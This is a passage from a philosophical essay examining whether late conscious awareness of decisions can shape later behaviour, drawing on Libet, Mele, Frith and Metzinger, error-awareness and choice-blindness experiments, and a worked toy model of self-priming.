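Mele also thinks research on if-then plans provides hard evidence against Wegner. He uses it to argue against what he calls scientific epiphenomenalism, the thesis that neither conscious intentions nor the brain states that go with them help cause the actions people intend. If people who consciously form a plan perform the planned action more often than a comparison group, the plan or its brain state seems to be one of the causes.

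Random assignment makes this argument much stronger. Outside the laboratory, worry about her health could make a woman more likely both to plan a screening appointment and to attend it. When experimenters decide at random who makes a plan, worried women should be about equally common in both groups. The difference in attendance must then come from something that happened after the experimenters gave the instruction.

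The conscious plan and the action could still have a common cause that begins with the instruction. Reading the question might set off an unconscious process that links breakfast to phoning the surgery and, as a side effect, produces a conscious thought about phoning after breakfast. The evidence about distal plans also doesn't show that *proximal* intentions cause anything. Wegner was mainly concerned with proximal intentions, so he could be right about the moment of action even if he was wrong about plans.

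### The plan's content, or awareness of it?

A sceptic can therefore reply that the experiments show only that the plan's content had an effect, since an unconscious plan with the same content might have worked just as well.

Mele considers a similar reply, that people would have acted anyway if they had decided unconsciously, so the conscious decision did nothing. He answers that this reasoning is faulty. In his example, Billy's sister drives him to work and he arrives at noon. If she hadn't, his brother would have, and Billy would still have arrived at noon. Her driving is nevertheless one of the causes of his arrival.

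Mele is right that a cause can have a backup, but this doesn't fully answer the sceptic's objection. Suppose Billy's sister was wearing a red coat when she drove him to work. The coat had nothing to do with his getting there. The sceptic suspects that awareness is like the coat, a feature of the plan that doesn't help bring about the action.

To test this, researchers would need people who hold the same if-then plan without being aware of it. Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, give a reason to doubt that this is possible. They accept that conscious thought is too slow to start a movement, but argue that people need it to combine words into sentences, because unconscious processes can handle only single words. If they are right, nobody could unconsciously take in a sentence such as "If I finish breakfast, then I will phone the surgery".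 People would then need consciousness to form the plan from an instruction, though not to store it or act on it.

Some experiments suggest that unconscious influences can be more sophisticated than this. Schlosser reviews studies in which people who saw words related to rudeness or helping were then more likely to behave rudely or helpfully. Some attempts to repeat the best-known of these experiments failed or found much smaller effects. Even if the results are sound, making someone generally more helpful is very different from giving them a plan to phone a surgery after breakfast.

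Sheeran and colleagues found that plans worked better when people rehearsed them. This fits the view that conscious attention strengthens a plan, but repetition might do so without awareness. So there is good evidence that consciously made plans affect later actions, but weaker evidence that awareness itself is responsible.

Experiments can't test one version of the sceptic's reply. Someone could say that the brain state that goes with a conscious plan affects what we do, but that the conscious plan itself doesn't. As Mele notes, scientists can't separate the two to see what each does alone. This objection doesn't depend on when we become aware of our decisions, though.

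### Does the plan begin unconsciously too?

Schlosser warns that earlier decisions may have unconscious precursors of their own. If the driver's resolution had one, she would still have programmed herself, but an unconscious process would have determined what she resolved to do.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers raises a similar worry without relying on brain recordings. Vierkant (2015) explains in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?* that philosophers commonly assume people acquire an intention by settling the question of what to do. Carruthers argues that people never settle this question consciously, even when they tell themselves in inner speech that they intend something. On this view, the driver's silent "from now on I'll brake" is not what settled the question.

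Slors can accept much of this, since he allows that an unconscious preference may be the deciding factor in deliberation. He needs only the weaker claim that she wouldn't have reached the decision without some conscious steps, such as reading the fine and thinking about what another one would cost.

Mele argues more generally that a conscious plan can cause an action even if unconscious brain activity caused the plan. When someone lights a firecracker, the burning fuse causes the explosion even though lighting the fuse caused it to burn. Pacherie adds that unconscious processes have earlier causes too. If having an earlier cause disqualified conscious intentions as causes, it would also disqualify the readiness potential.

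This answer doesn't work if the precursor bypasses the plan, as on the common-cause hypothesis, but finding a precursor wouldn't show that it does.

The planning experiments also suggest what some of these precursors are. In the screening study, the women planned their appointments in response to a question on a questionnaire. Any unconscious activity just before each plan probably included reading and understanding that question. With a different question, many of the women would have made a different plan or none.

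None of this meets Libet's demand for an undetermined conscious step. But premise 5 is about a more ordinary kind of control, which people can have over their later actions even if their plans have causes. The driver resolved to brake because she got a fine, and without it she would probably still speed up at yellow lights.

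## Can awareness that comes after a decision change later decisions?

A man in a meeting snaps at a colleague. He speaks before he realises that he is going to, so his awareness of the remark comes too late to cause it. Then he sees her face and wishes he had kept quiet, and when she speaks again ten minutes later, he stays silent. His awareness of the first remark did not initiate any action, but if it helped him to stay silent the second time, premise 5 is false.

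Libet's timing argument relies on the rule that a cause must come before its effect. On his figures, the readiness potential (RP) begins 550 ms before a movement and awareness of the decision comes 200 ms before it, so the awareness can't have caused the RP. But suppose a student in the experiment flexes again ten seconds later. By the time the second RP begins, the student has been aware of the first decision for 9.65 seconds. That awareness came too late to cause the first RP, but early enough to influence the second action. The timing alone doesn't show whether it does.

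### Regret and disappointment

In *What's the Use of Consciousness?* (2016), the psychologist Chris Frith and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accept that the experience of controlling an action seems to come too late to cause that action. They argue that the experience is useful because it affects later choices, and their main example is regret.

*Action, agency and responsibility* (Frith, 2013) distinguishes regret from disappointment. People feel disappointed when an outcome is worse than they expected, and they feel regret when they learn that they would have done better by choosing differently. Suppose a woman makes a sealed bid of £80 for a painting that is worth £100 to her. She is disappointed if she hears only that she lost, but she regrets her bid if she hears that the winner bid £82, because she could have bid £83 and got the painting for £17 less than it was worth to her.

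Regret also depends on having made the choice oneself. People feel less regret when a group decided by majority vote, even if they voted with the majority, and when they did what they usually do.

The woman's regret comes after the auction and can't change her bid. Anticipated regret comes earlier, when she is still deciding what to bid and imagines how she would feel if she narrowly lost. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay tested the effect of anticipated regret in 2007. Some bidders knew that if they lost, they would learn the winning bid, while others knew they would learn only that they had lost. The first group bid higher. They bid before learning the winning bid, so only the expectation of learning it could have made the difference. This result may not be robust, because Peter Katuščák and colleagues later ran similar auctions with many more people and found no such effect.

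Some of the evidence on felt regret comes from people with brain damage. In a 2004 experiment, Nathalie Camille and colleagues had people choose between two gambles and sometimes showed them what the other gamble would have paid. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, did not seem to feel regret, and the prospect of regret did not influence their choices. A brain-scanning study by Giorgio Coricelli and colleagues linked anticipated regret to activity in the same region. These findings fit the idea that people learn to anticipate regret by having felt it. But the damage may instead have removed an ability that both felt and anticipated regret require, such as comparing what happened with what might have happened.

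Feeling regret doesn't always improve the next decision, either. Regret is associated with brooding, anxiety and depression, and people took longer to fall asleep when experimenters made them feel it. Frith and Metzinger themselves describe research on the effects of regret as still in its infancy.

### How regret could change the next choice

Frith and Metzinger's argument runs roughly as follows:

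1. A person acts, and becomes aware, perhaps late, that she did it and that she could have done something else.
2. She learns that the action turned out badly for her or for other people, and feels regret.
3. Regret hurts, and she can't distance herself from it, because she experiences the person who acted as herself.
4. She wants to avoid feeling it again, so the next time she chooses, she takes into account how much regret each option might bring.
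5. Other people can ask her why she did it. She can tell them what she was aware of, and offer an excuse or accept the blame. Over time, the group's expectations become part of how she judges her own actions.

The fifth step extends the argument beyond private learning. In some economic games, each player can put money into a common fund that benefits everybody. Players who take the benefits without contributing discourage the others, and contributions fall. Contributions recover if players can pay to fine the free riders. But when Tania Singer and colleagues told participants that some players were following written instructions, participants neither punished those players for meanness nor rewarded them for generosity, even though those players behaved just like the ones who chose for themselves.

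This shows that people care whether someone acted deliberately, but not that the conscious experience of the player being judged had any effect, since the result depended entirely on what the participants believed about that player. The experience matters only if it helps people give a true account of themselves, for example by telling others that they knocked a glass over by accident. Not every society gives such accounts much weight. The Mopan Maya of Central America punish people according to the damage they caused, and offenders there seldom plead that they didn't mean it.

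Frith and Metzinger also cite experiments in which people read that free will is an illusion and then cheated more, helped less, or slowed down less after making a mistake. They take this as evidence that people's beliefs about their own agency affect their behaviour. This evidence is now weak because several later attempts to repeat the cheating result failed.

A more basic difficulty is that people can be wrong about what they chose. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they preferred. The experimenters then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On a few trials they used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph instead, and most of the time people explained why they had preferred it. Somebody who can't tell which face he picked a moment ago might also regret the wrong decision. Frith accepts that talking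 about our actions produces "consensus about the causes of behaviour, but not necessarily accuracy". Consensus may be enough to keep a group together, but learning requires accuracy, because a person who misremembers what she did will correct the wrong thing. Such mistakes are presumably more likely with two similar faces than with an insult to a colleague.

The belief that one could have done otherwise might also be mistaken, as Frith and Metzinger allow, but their argument does not require it to be true. Even if the man in the meeting could not have kept quiet the first time, the thought that he could have may help keep him quiet the second time.

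### Could the same learning happen without awareness?

The stages of this process that look most like learning don't obviously need consciousness. In Frith's example, you play stone in a game of stone–paper–scissors and lose to paper. A very simple learner would only lower its estimate of stone's value. A learner that considers the alternatives would also raise its estimate of scissors, which would have won.

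Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Every estimate starts at 0, and after each round the learner moves an estimate halfway towards the score that the move earned or would have earned:

| Estimates after one round | Stone | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only from the move played | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning from the other moves too | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Monkeys can learn from actions they didn't take, and so can a computer program of a few lines. An agent can therefore learn from a round of rock-paper-scissors that it should have played scissors, without feeling regret.

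Frith and Metzinger reply that regret requires treating one course of events as real and another as merely possible. They think only conscious experience does this, because unconscious brain processes represent only probabilities and never mark anything as simply a fact. They conclude that a creature without experience could not behave exactly like a human being, since it would lack this ability. This is the least convincing part of their case. A chess program keeps the actual position separate from the thousands it is evaluating, and nobody thinks it has to be conscious to do so.

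Their claim that regret motivates people because it hurts is better supported, but their own review includes a partial counterexample. In an experiment by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues, thirsty people poured and drank more after smiling faces had appeared too briefly for them to notice, although they were unaware of any change in their mood. An unconscious emotion can apparently affect how much someone drinks, but this is weak evidence that one could make a man treat his colleague better for the next month.

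### Changing when people think they decided

None of these experiments measured awareness as Libet did, by asking people when they became aware of deciding (the W time). In *Temporal experience modifies future thoughts*, Eve Isham (2020) asked whether changing the W time would change anything that came after it. She used the method of an earlier experiment she had worked on, in which a beep shortly after a movement made people report a later decision time.

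Forty-eight students at the University of California, Davis, listened to 111 statements and pressed a key to agree or disagree with each. Some statements were trivial, such as "I like red more than blue". Others were about what it would be acceptable to sacrifice to save a village, from food to a child. The deciding word always came last so students could not make up their minds early. Meanwhile, a dot circled a clock face every three seconds.

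Half the students noted where the clock's dot was when they first felt an inkling of their decision, and reported it after pressing the key. The other half watched the same clock but reported no time. Everyone then rated how difficult the decision had been, from 1 to 5. A tone sounded 40 ms after the key press in one block of trials but not in the other.

| | No tone | Tone after the key press |
|---|---|---|
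| Reported decision time (24 students) | 411 ms before the press | 371 ms before the press |
| Difficulty rating, same students | 2.08 | 2.21 |
| Difficulty rating, students who reported no time (24) | 2.31 | 2.27 |

The tone made students report deciding about 40 ms later, and they also rated the decisions as slightly harder. The tone had no reliable effect on the ratings in the group that reported no time. It also didn't reliably change how long students took to respond. Isham concludes that the experience of having decided late made a decision seem harder.

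Students might instead have inferred when they had decided from how hard the decision seemed. To test this, Isham gave 24 new participants 30 statements that other students had rated as moderately difficult, and told them that an earlier survey had found half easy and half difficult. These labels shifted the average difficulty rating from 1.91 to 2.40, but the reported decision times, 467 and 450 ms before the key press, did not differ reliably.

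This is direct evidence that late awareness might have consequences, but it is weak. The rating changed by 0.13 on a five-point scale, and the data were only about two and a half times more probable if the tone affected the ratings than if it didn't. The tone may also have influenced the reported time and the rating separately. For instance, it could have made the clock position harder to remember, and that extra effort may have affected how students rated the decision. This would explain why the effect appeared only in the group that had to remember a position, and the second experiment doesn't rule it out. Isham also suggests that the tone may have slowed students' processing of the time, or that reporting a late time may simply have primed them to give a higher number. She calls for replications.

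The students were also judging a decision they had already made. To show that late awareness changes later decisions, an experimenter would have to find that students who thought one choice was hard made the next one differently.

A much larger difference in the same experiment comes closer to that. Students who had to report when they decided pressed the key an average of 1.16 seconds after the statement ended, compared with 2.03 seconds for the others. Isham suggests that noticing the start of a decision made students feel less need to deliberate further. If so, awareness of an early leaning changed what they did next within the same trial. But they may have concentrated harder because they had more to do, or hurried to answer before they forgot where the dot had been.

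### Consciousness as memory

A more radical view is that awareness comes late because it is a kind of memory. Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, start from episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events from one's past. It is a poor record of the past, since people forget a great deal and remember things that never happened. It makes more sense as a system for recombining parts of past events to plan for the future. Budson and colleagues propose that consciousness first evolved as part of this system, and that people later used it for problem solving, abstract thought and language.

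They support the theory with cases in which awareness seems to arrive in the wrong order. If someone taps your arm rapidly, five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder, it feels as though a rabbit were hopping up your arm at even intervals. You feel some of the wrist taps partway to the elbow, although they came before any tap at the elbow. Your experience of the early taps must therefore depend on the later ones. This is puzzling if we are conscious of events as they happen, but not if consciousness is a memory that the brain puts together shortly afterwards.

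According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter gave patients with electrodes in the motor cortex a button for advancing a slide projector. The button was a dummy, and signals from the electrodes advanced the slides. The patients said the projector advanced just as they were about to press the button, but before they had decided to.

Fast decisions also pose a problem. A professional baseball batter has about 125 ms after the pitcher releases the ball to decide whether to swing. If awareness takes half a second to develop, as Libet believed, the batter has decided and the ball has crossed the plate before he consciously sees the pitch.

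Boston University's *Researchers Explain the Neural Mechanisms That Enable Conscious Experience* (2026) describes the latest version of the theory, which Andrew Budson developed with Hinze Hogendoorn and Donna Rose Addis. In this theory, conscious decisions are memories of earlier unconscious ones, and the purpose of consciousness is to use past information to understand the present, imagine possible futures and plan. If that is right, it is a mistake to look for conscious control in the half-second before an action. The baseball player can't consciously decide how to respond to a pitch, but he can remember how it curved and stand differently for the next.

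If the theory is right, late awareness is expected rather than a problem, but it is less clear whether awareness has any control. Budson told the news site The Debrief that "a vast majority, if not all" of human behaviour happens unconsciously. If that includes planning, people plan unconsciously too and only remember having planned. The theory counts against premise 5 only if consciously remembering an event contributes to the plan.

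Christopher Madan's *Memory and Consciousness* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. Drawing on research with other animals, Madan argues that consciousness is possible without episodic memory and that an episodic memory can be accessed without conscious retrieval. The first point is probably compatible with Budson and colleagues' view, because they also count sensory, working and factual memory as parts of the conscious memory system. The second is a bigger problem for them, because if a memory of an event can guide behaviour without anyone consciously recalling it, the player might adjust his stance just as well without awareness.

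### The rainbow

In *Chasing the Rainbow* (2017), David Oakley and Peter Halligan defend more or less this position for everything people do. They divide consciousness into its contents and the experience of having them. In their account, unconscious systems in the brain select a small part of their own activity and turn it into a running story about the self, called the personal narrative. Awareness accompanies this story as a rainbow accompanies sunlight and rain. It is real, but it does not influence the process that produces it.

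On this account, unconscious systems made the man snap, registered his colleague's expression, and added to the narrative that he had been rude and was sorry. They stored this addition in memory and used it ten minutes later to keep him quiet. Oakley and Halligan accept that the stored narrative is "an important reference point for future action". They also think it is valuable because people can share it, which lets others predict their behavior and makes laws and customs possible. They still believe in personal responsibility, which they place in the unconsciously produced intentions that enter the narrative.

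Oakley and Halligan agree with Frith and Metzinger about nearly every step from the insult to the silence. Both sides think that the brain's record of what a person did affects what the person does later, and that telling others about it matters. They disagree about whether the fact that the man *feels* sorry makes any difference. Wegner's common-cause hypothesis concerned a conscious thought and the action that follows it, and Oakley and Halligan extend it to everything a person later learns from the action.

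Oakley and Halligan compare awareness to a rainbow, which doesn't affect the rain, and to the biologist Thomas Huxley's example of a steam whistle, which doesn't drive the locomotive. These comparisons support their view less than they seem to, because the light that forms a rainbow can make a driver slow down to look, and a whistle can clear people off the track ahead. To be a mere accompaniment in Oakley and Halligan's sense, awareness would have to have no effects at all, even on what people say about it. They accept that, on their view, awareness doesn't cause people to talk about being aware. But then a person's report of being aware would be the same with or without awareness, and Oakley and Halligan concede that such a report can't confirm that awareness is present.

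### Errors that people notice and errors they miss

A less extreme sceptic could claim that people correct themselves equally well whether or not they notice what they did. This claim is easier to test, and mistakes are a good way to test it because people notice some and miss others.

Some corrections don't need awareness. Frith and Metzinger describe a study in which people on a treadmill were told to change their pace if the treadmill began to respond differently. They changed it correctly for about six seconds before they reported noticing anything. In another study, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly inserted errors into what skilled typists saw on the screen. The typists slowed down after their own errors but not after the inserted ones, although they couldn't say which were which.

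The brain also reacts within 50 to 100 ms of a wrong response, when a negative signal appears over the front of the head. This signal can appear even when the person doesn't notice the error. *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following errors* links the signal's strength on single trials to a shift of attention that begins almost at once, and suggests that this shift may not require conscious awareness of the error.

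In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) compared noticed and unnoticed errors in the same people. Sixty-three participants each saw 1,000 numbers and pressed one of two buttons to show whether each number was above or below 55. They had to press a third button for 49, for 62, and for any number that appeared twice in a row. These special cases made it easy to make mistakes. After every response, participants indicated whether they thought it was correct. They got about 13% of the trials wrong and noticed 58% of those errors.

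Participants took 11.5 ms longer to respond to the next number after an error they had noticed than after a correct response, but they did not reliably slow down after an error they had missed. Noticing an error was therefore associated with a change in what they did next, though the change didn't clearly help them. Their accuracy was slightly higher after both kinds of error, but neither improvement was reliable after the researchers controlled for other influences. After noticed errors, participants were also more easily distracted by the size of the printed number, which was irrelevant to the task.

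Several other experiments found more slowing after noticed errors, some found no slowing at all, and a few found that people sped up. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) summarise the field by saying that people adjust even after errors they miss, but seem to do so more effectively after errors they notice, though the findings remain inconsistent. Researchers also disagree about whether slowing down is useful. It may be caution or a brief disruption caused by something rare and unpleasant.

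Niessen and colleagues also explain that the comparison is hard to make because experimenters can't randomly assign which errors a person will notice. People may miss an error because they saw the stimulus badly and were guessing, or because their attention had drifted, and either could also affect their next response. To address this, the researchers designed a game-like task in which people identify one of four coloured objects from clues. The task, which adjusts its time limit to each person's accuracy, is meant to produce many missed errors that the player could in principle have noticed.

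These experiments are weak evidence against the claim that noticing makes no difference. They test only learning in the second or two after a wrong key press. The man in the meeting has to connect a remark with a facial expression and a rule about manners, remember the lesson for ten minutes, and apply it to a sentence he has never said before. If awareness helps people learn, it is more likely to help in his situation than in choosing between two buttons, but nobody has tested this by comparing noticed and unnoticed insults.

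Oakley and Halligan could accept any result of this kind. They would expect noticed errors to have different effects because noticed errors enter the personal narrative, and they would say that the narrative caused those effects while awareness only accompanied it. As with conscious plans, no experiment can separate the two if they always occur together. Their objection also doesn't depend on timing. Even if the man had been aware of his intention to snap well before the remark, they would say that his awareness had no influence on what he did.

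## What would a feedback loop of self-priming require?

The man who snapped at his colleague became aware of what he had done, and he was in a different state ten minutes later, when he had another chance to snap and kept quiet. If people go through this loop often, awareness that always comes late could still shape much of what they do, including things they do without thinking.

In psychology, priming happens when exposure to one thing biases a person's response to another. Someone who has just read "bread", for example, recognises "butter" a little faster. In self-priming, a person's awareness of his own decision biases his later responses. The term isn't established in this sense, and the six conditions below are a reconstruction rather than a published theory.

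The philosopher Shaun Gallagher presents a similar idea in *Intentionality and Intentional Action* (2005). He argues that even if the sense of controlling an action begins as a by-product of brain activity, it is "a real force that counts in the formation of our future action". Bonn's model of free will contains two feedback loops, one that recombines stored memories and one that starts and monitors actions. More speculatively, Farhadi (2025), in *Awareness, Automation, and the Illusion of Free Will*, proposes that choices people make with awareness become automatic routines through repetition. His opening example of pond fish that learned to approach him at feeding time illustrates learning but doesn't show that awareness was involved. None of these proposals includes an experiment in which awareness changes the outcome.

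### How well priming replicates

Wheeler, DeMarree and Petty, in *Understanding Prime-to-Behavior Effects*, define behavioural priming as what happens when a word or picture activates a concept that then influences what someone does, without the person being aware of the connection. In the best-known experiment, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. A 2014 handbook, *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, called it "virtually axiomatic" among social psychologists that mere exposure to such words or pictures can influence judgements, goals and actions.

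The evidence was already in doubt by then. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed the walkers with infrared sensors and found that people slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. In *Free will without consciousness?* (2022), Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues list other problems, such as a failure to replicate the finding that food smells influence which food people choose. They add that some experiments with supposedly invisible primes did not check on every trial whether people had seen them.

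Evidence for priming can be weak, as an experiment on free will shows. Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues (2014), in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, had students read an essay against free will in one session and a neutral essay in another. People usually perceive a key press and the tone it causes as closer together in time than they are, and this effect averaged 77 ms after the essay against free will and 100 ms after the neutral one. The difference was statistically significant only in a test for a change in the predicted direction, and then barely (*p* = 0.048).

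Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined about 350 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.37, which hardly changed when they corrected for unpublished failures. I would still trust a large replication more than this average, because the correction relies on guesses about what went unpublished, while researchers who plan a replication usually publish whatever they find. According to Lumen Learning's *States of Consciousness*, most of the controversy is about social priming, not about language effects such as "bread" priming "butter".

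Self-priming doesn't depend on the disputed experiments, because a person knows about his own outburst and may care about it, whereas the words about old age were a faint hint that nobody was supposed to notice. But this difference also means that priming research can't be used to support the feedback loop, which needs separate evidence.

### Six conditions

For late awareness to give a person control over later decisions, the loop would have to meet six conditions:

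1. The person's awareness carries information about the decision. If the man knows only that the room has gone quiet, he can't tell what to change.
2. A trace of this information lasts. If he forgets the remark at once, he meets the next provocation exactly as he met the first.
3. The trace alters later decisions. Plenty of people remember all their outbursts and go on having them.
4. The effect runs through awareness, and not only through the process that caused the awareness. Otherwise he would have learned just as much without noticing.
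5. The loop closes before the next relevant decision.
6. The change follows the person's own evaluation. If noticing his outbursts made him snap more often, against his own wishes, the loop would be working against him.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A thermostat registers the temperature and responds to it in time, but has no awareness to mediate the effect. Someone who feels guilty about their bad temper may be fully aware of it and still not change.

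Gallagher illustrates the timing condition with a man who is walking towards a car accident to help when something moves in the grass by his feet. He jumps after about 200 ms, before he realises what is happening. After about a second he is aware of it, after two seconds he recognises a harmless snake, and after three he decides to carry on to the accident. His awareness comes too late to affect the jump, but early enough to affect his decision to carry on.

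### A toy model

A toy model makes the loop easier to follow. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything that corresponds to them:

b(n+1) = λb(n) + αa(n)r(n)

- b(n) is the man's bias towards snapping when he faces his *n*th provocation. It starts at 0.
- λ is the share of the bias that lasts from one decision to the next (0.8).
- a(n) is 1 if he becomes aware of what he did and 0 if he does not.
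- r(n) is his evaluation of what he did. It is −1 when he snaps and disapproves.
- α is the strength of the effect of one noticed and evaluated decision (0.4).

After one noticed lapse, the bias is 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 × (−1) = −0.4. After a second it is 0.8 × (−0.4) − 0.4 = −0.72, and after a third it is −0.976. If he notices none of the lapses, a(n) is always 0 and the bias stays at 0.

To turn the bias into behaviour, suppose that the chance of snapping is 1/(1 + e^(−b)), a standard curve that gives 50% when the bias is 0:

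| | At the start | After 1 lapse | After 2 lapses | After 3 lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, lapses noticed | 0 | −0.4 | −0.72 | −0.976 |
| Chance of snapping next time | 50% | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Bias, lapses unnoticed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of snapping next time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The table shows three lapses in a row. But as he improves, he has fewer lapses to learn from, and the effect of the old ones fades. If r is 0 whenever he keeps quiet, the bias eventually hovers around −0.67, and he snaps about one time in three. If he noticed only half his lapses, he would snap about two times in five. If he noticed every lapse but the bias faded by 5% at each decision instead of 20%, he would snap about one time in five. So in this model he never stops altogether, and how long the trace lasts matters as much as how often he notices.

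The evaluation can also make outbursts more likely. If he enjoys the effect of his remarks, r is +1, and three noticed outbursts raise the chance of another from 50% to 73%, even though he is just as aware as before.

The model can't be evidence for any of the six conditions, because they are built into it. In particular, multiplying by a(n) simply assumes that the effect runs through awareness. A sceptic could replace a(n) with u(n), which stands for how strongly the brain registers a lapse unconsciously:

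b(n+1) = λb(n) + αu(n)r(n)

Suppose that u is 1 for glaring lapses and 0 for slight ones, and that people become aware of the glaring ones as a side effect. Only the noticed lapses would then change later behaviour, exactly as in the table, even though awareness had no effect. Comparing lapses that people happen to notice with those they miss therefore can't show whether awareness affects later behaviour.

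### Varying only awareness

An experiment could separate the two equations by changing whether people become aware of a lapse while leaving everything before that moment alone.

For example, people could say that they want to divide money fairly, then repeatedly split small sums with a partner under time pressure. Sometimes they will keep too much. After each such lapse, a computer would randomly ask either "How much did you just keep?" or an equally hard question about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the screen's border. Neither question tells people anything new about the division. Because the question is chosen at random, the unconscious registration of the lapse should be equally strong in both conditions on average.

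With the toy model's numbers, people who had to think about what they kept would have a 27% chance of another lapse after three lapses. People who answered the irrelevant question and never noticed their lapses would still have a 50% chance if the effect depends only on awareness, or a 27% chance if it depends only on unconscious registration. Anything in between would suggest that both contribute.

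Experimenters would need to check that the second group stayed unaware, but asking people whether they noticed a lapse is likely to make them notice it. The experimenters could ask on a few random occasions and leave those people's later decisions out of the comparison. The question about money might also do more than produce awareness, since it hints that the experimenter cares about the amount. To test this, they could ask another group how much the *partner* kept last time, which gives the same hint without drawing attention to people's own decisions.

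Even a clean result wouldn't answer Oakley and Halligan's objection. *Experience and Autonomy* distinguishes what conscious experience might do to guide behaviour from what conscious *processes* do, and the experiment would test only the processes. Testing those would be enough to answer the question raised by Libet's timing.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nobody seems to have run exactly this experiment, but research on choice blindness comes close. In these studies, people choose one of two photographed faces, receive the other, and often explain why they preferred the one they received. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked whether people's false belief that they chose that face affects their next choice.

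Forty people, most of them students, chose the more attractive face from each of fifteen pairs. For six pairs they also had to explain their choice, and for three of those the experimenter secretly handed them the face they had rejected. They rated both faces, then went through all the pairs again with no switches. Participants detected a third of the switches, including those they mentioned only at the end.

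Looking at a rejected face for longer might itself make it more attractive, so a second experiment tested this with forty more people. Half of them went through the same card trick, without the ratings. The others looked for ten seconds at either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, knowing which it was.

| What people received after choosing | How often they chose the same face again |
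|---|---|
| First experiment: the face they chose | 93.3% |
| First experiment: the rejected face, as if they had chosen it | 56.6% |
| Second experiment: the face they chose | 83.3% |
| Second experiment: the rejected face, as if they had chosen it | 61.6% |
| Second experiment: the chosen face, just to look at | 88.3% |
| Second experiment: the rejected face, just to look at | 78.3% |

This is evidence that what people believe they decided can affect their later choices. Whatever unconscious process produced the first choice favoured the face they actually picked. If that process alone had shaped the second choice, people should have picked the same face again about as often after a switch as without one. Instead, they shifted towards the face they thought they had chosen. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the belief in having made a choice, rather than the act of choosing, causes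 the change.

However, people also gave reasons for the "choice" aloud, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of explaining it. They also got the false information from someone else, not from their own awareness of deciding.

Some participants may also have noticed the switches without saying so. Johansson and colleagues cite eye recordings in which pupils widened more after detected switches than after undetected ones, but in later recordings pupils widened after switches whether or not people reported them. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Perhaps some of those who reported nothing were being polite, or trusted the experimenter more than their own memory. If they half knew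 what they had chosen, the later shift may have come partly from wanting to stay consistent with what they had just said.

### What happens to the trace

Choice blindness also offers a way to measure how long the trace lasts. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. After all the choices, people rated every face separately, and 25 of them rated the faces again online about 16 days later. The numbers below are the average gap between the chosen and the rejected face, in standardised units:

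| After the choice, people | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing more | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the switched choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, explaining a real choice widened the gap and explaining a false one narrowed it. Two weeks later, no reliable difference remained. This counts against a lasting loop, at least for strangers' faces that people had no reason to think about again.

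Other experiments have found longer effects, but many have a flaw. In the usual design, people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall, as if choosing had changed their preferences. But ratings are noisy, and the choice may only reveal a preference that the first rating missed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review by Keise Izuma and Kou Murayama, discusses this problem. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen demonstrated it by having people rate the objects twice *before* choosing. The ratings still moved towards the later choice, which couldn't have caused the change.

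In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported that patients with amnesia came to prefer what they had chosen. If that is right, the trace doesn't depend on consciously remembering the choice, and the loop might run without much awareness. But the study used the older method, which has this flaw, so it is weak evidence.

Having people choose "blind" avoids the problem, because the choice can't reveal a preference. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations whose names would supposedly flash up too briefly to see, but showed them only meaningless symbols. People later gave higher ratings to the destination they had supposedly chosen, and some of the change was still there up to three years later. But the average effect in four studies that dealt with the criticism was small (*d* = 0.26).

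In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people chose blind between two faces they liked equally and then learned that their choices had been random. Their ratings of the chosen faces still rose. Correcting the belief didn't remove its effect, which is good evidence that a trace can outlast the information that produced it. The result is less encouraging for the idea that such traces serve the person's considered judgement.

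### Does the loop need accurate awareness?

Choice blindness suggests that the loop can run on false information, because people can act on what they believe they decided even when they decided something else. Awareness of a decision can therefore have an effect even when it is inaccurate, but control requires it to be accurate.

Mudrik and colleagues define control as the ability to bring something, including one's own future action, "to be as you would have it to be". When people come to prefer a face they had judged less attractive, their later choice changes but comes no closer to what they would have it be. If the man in the meeting remembers his rudeness as admirable frankness, he may reward himself for the behaviour he meant to stop.

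Perfect accuracy is too much to expect, but the toy model gives a rough idea of how much error the loop can tolerate. Suppose that in a fraction *q* of noticed lapses he misremembers what he did and approves of it, so that r is +1 instead of −1. The average push from one lapse is then −0.4 × (1 − 2*q*). If he is wrong one time in ten, the push shrinks from −0.4 to −0.32 and he still improves, but if he is wrong half the time, it disappears. Such errors are presumably less common in ordinary life than in experiments that swap photographs, although, as Johansson and colleagues point out, nobody can count the mismatches they never notice.

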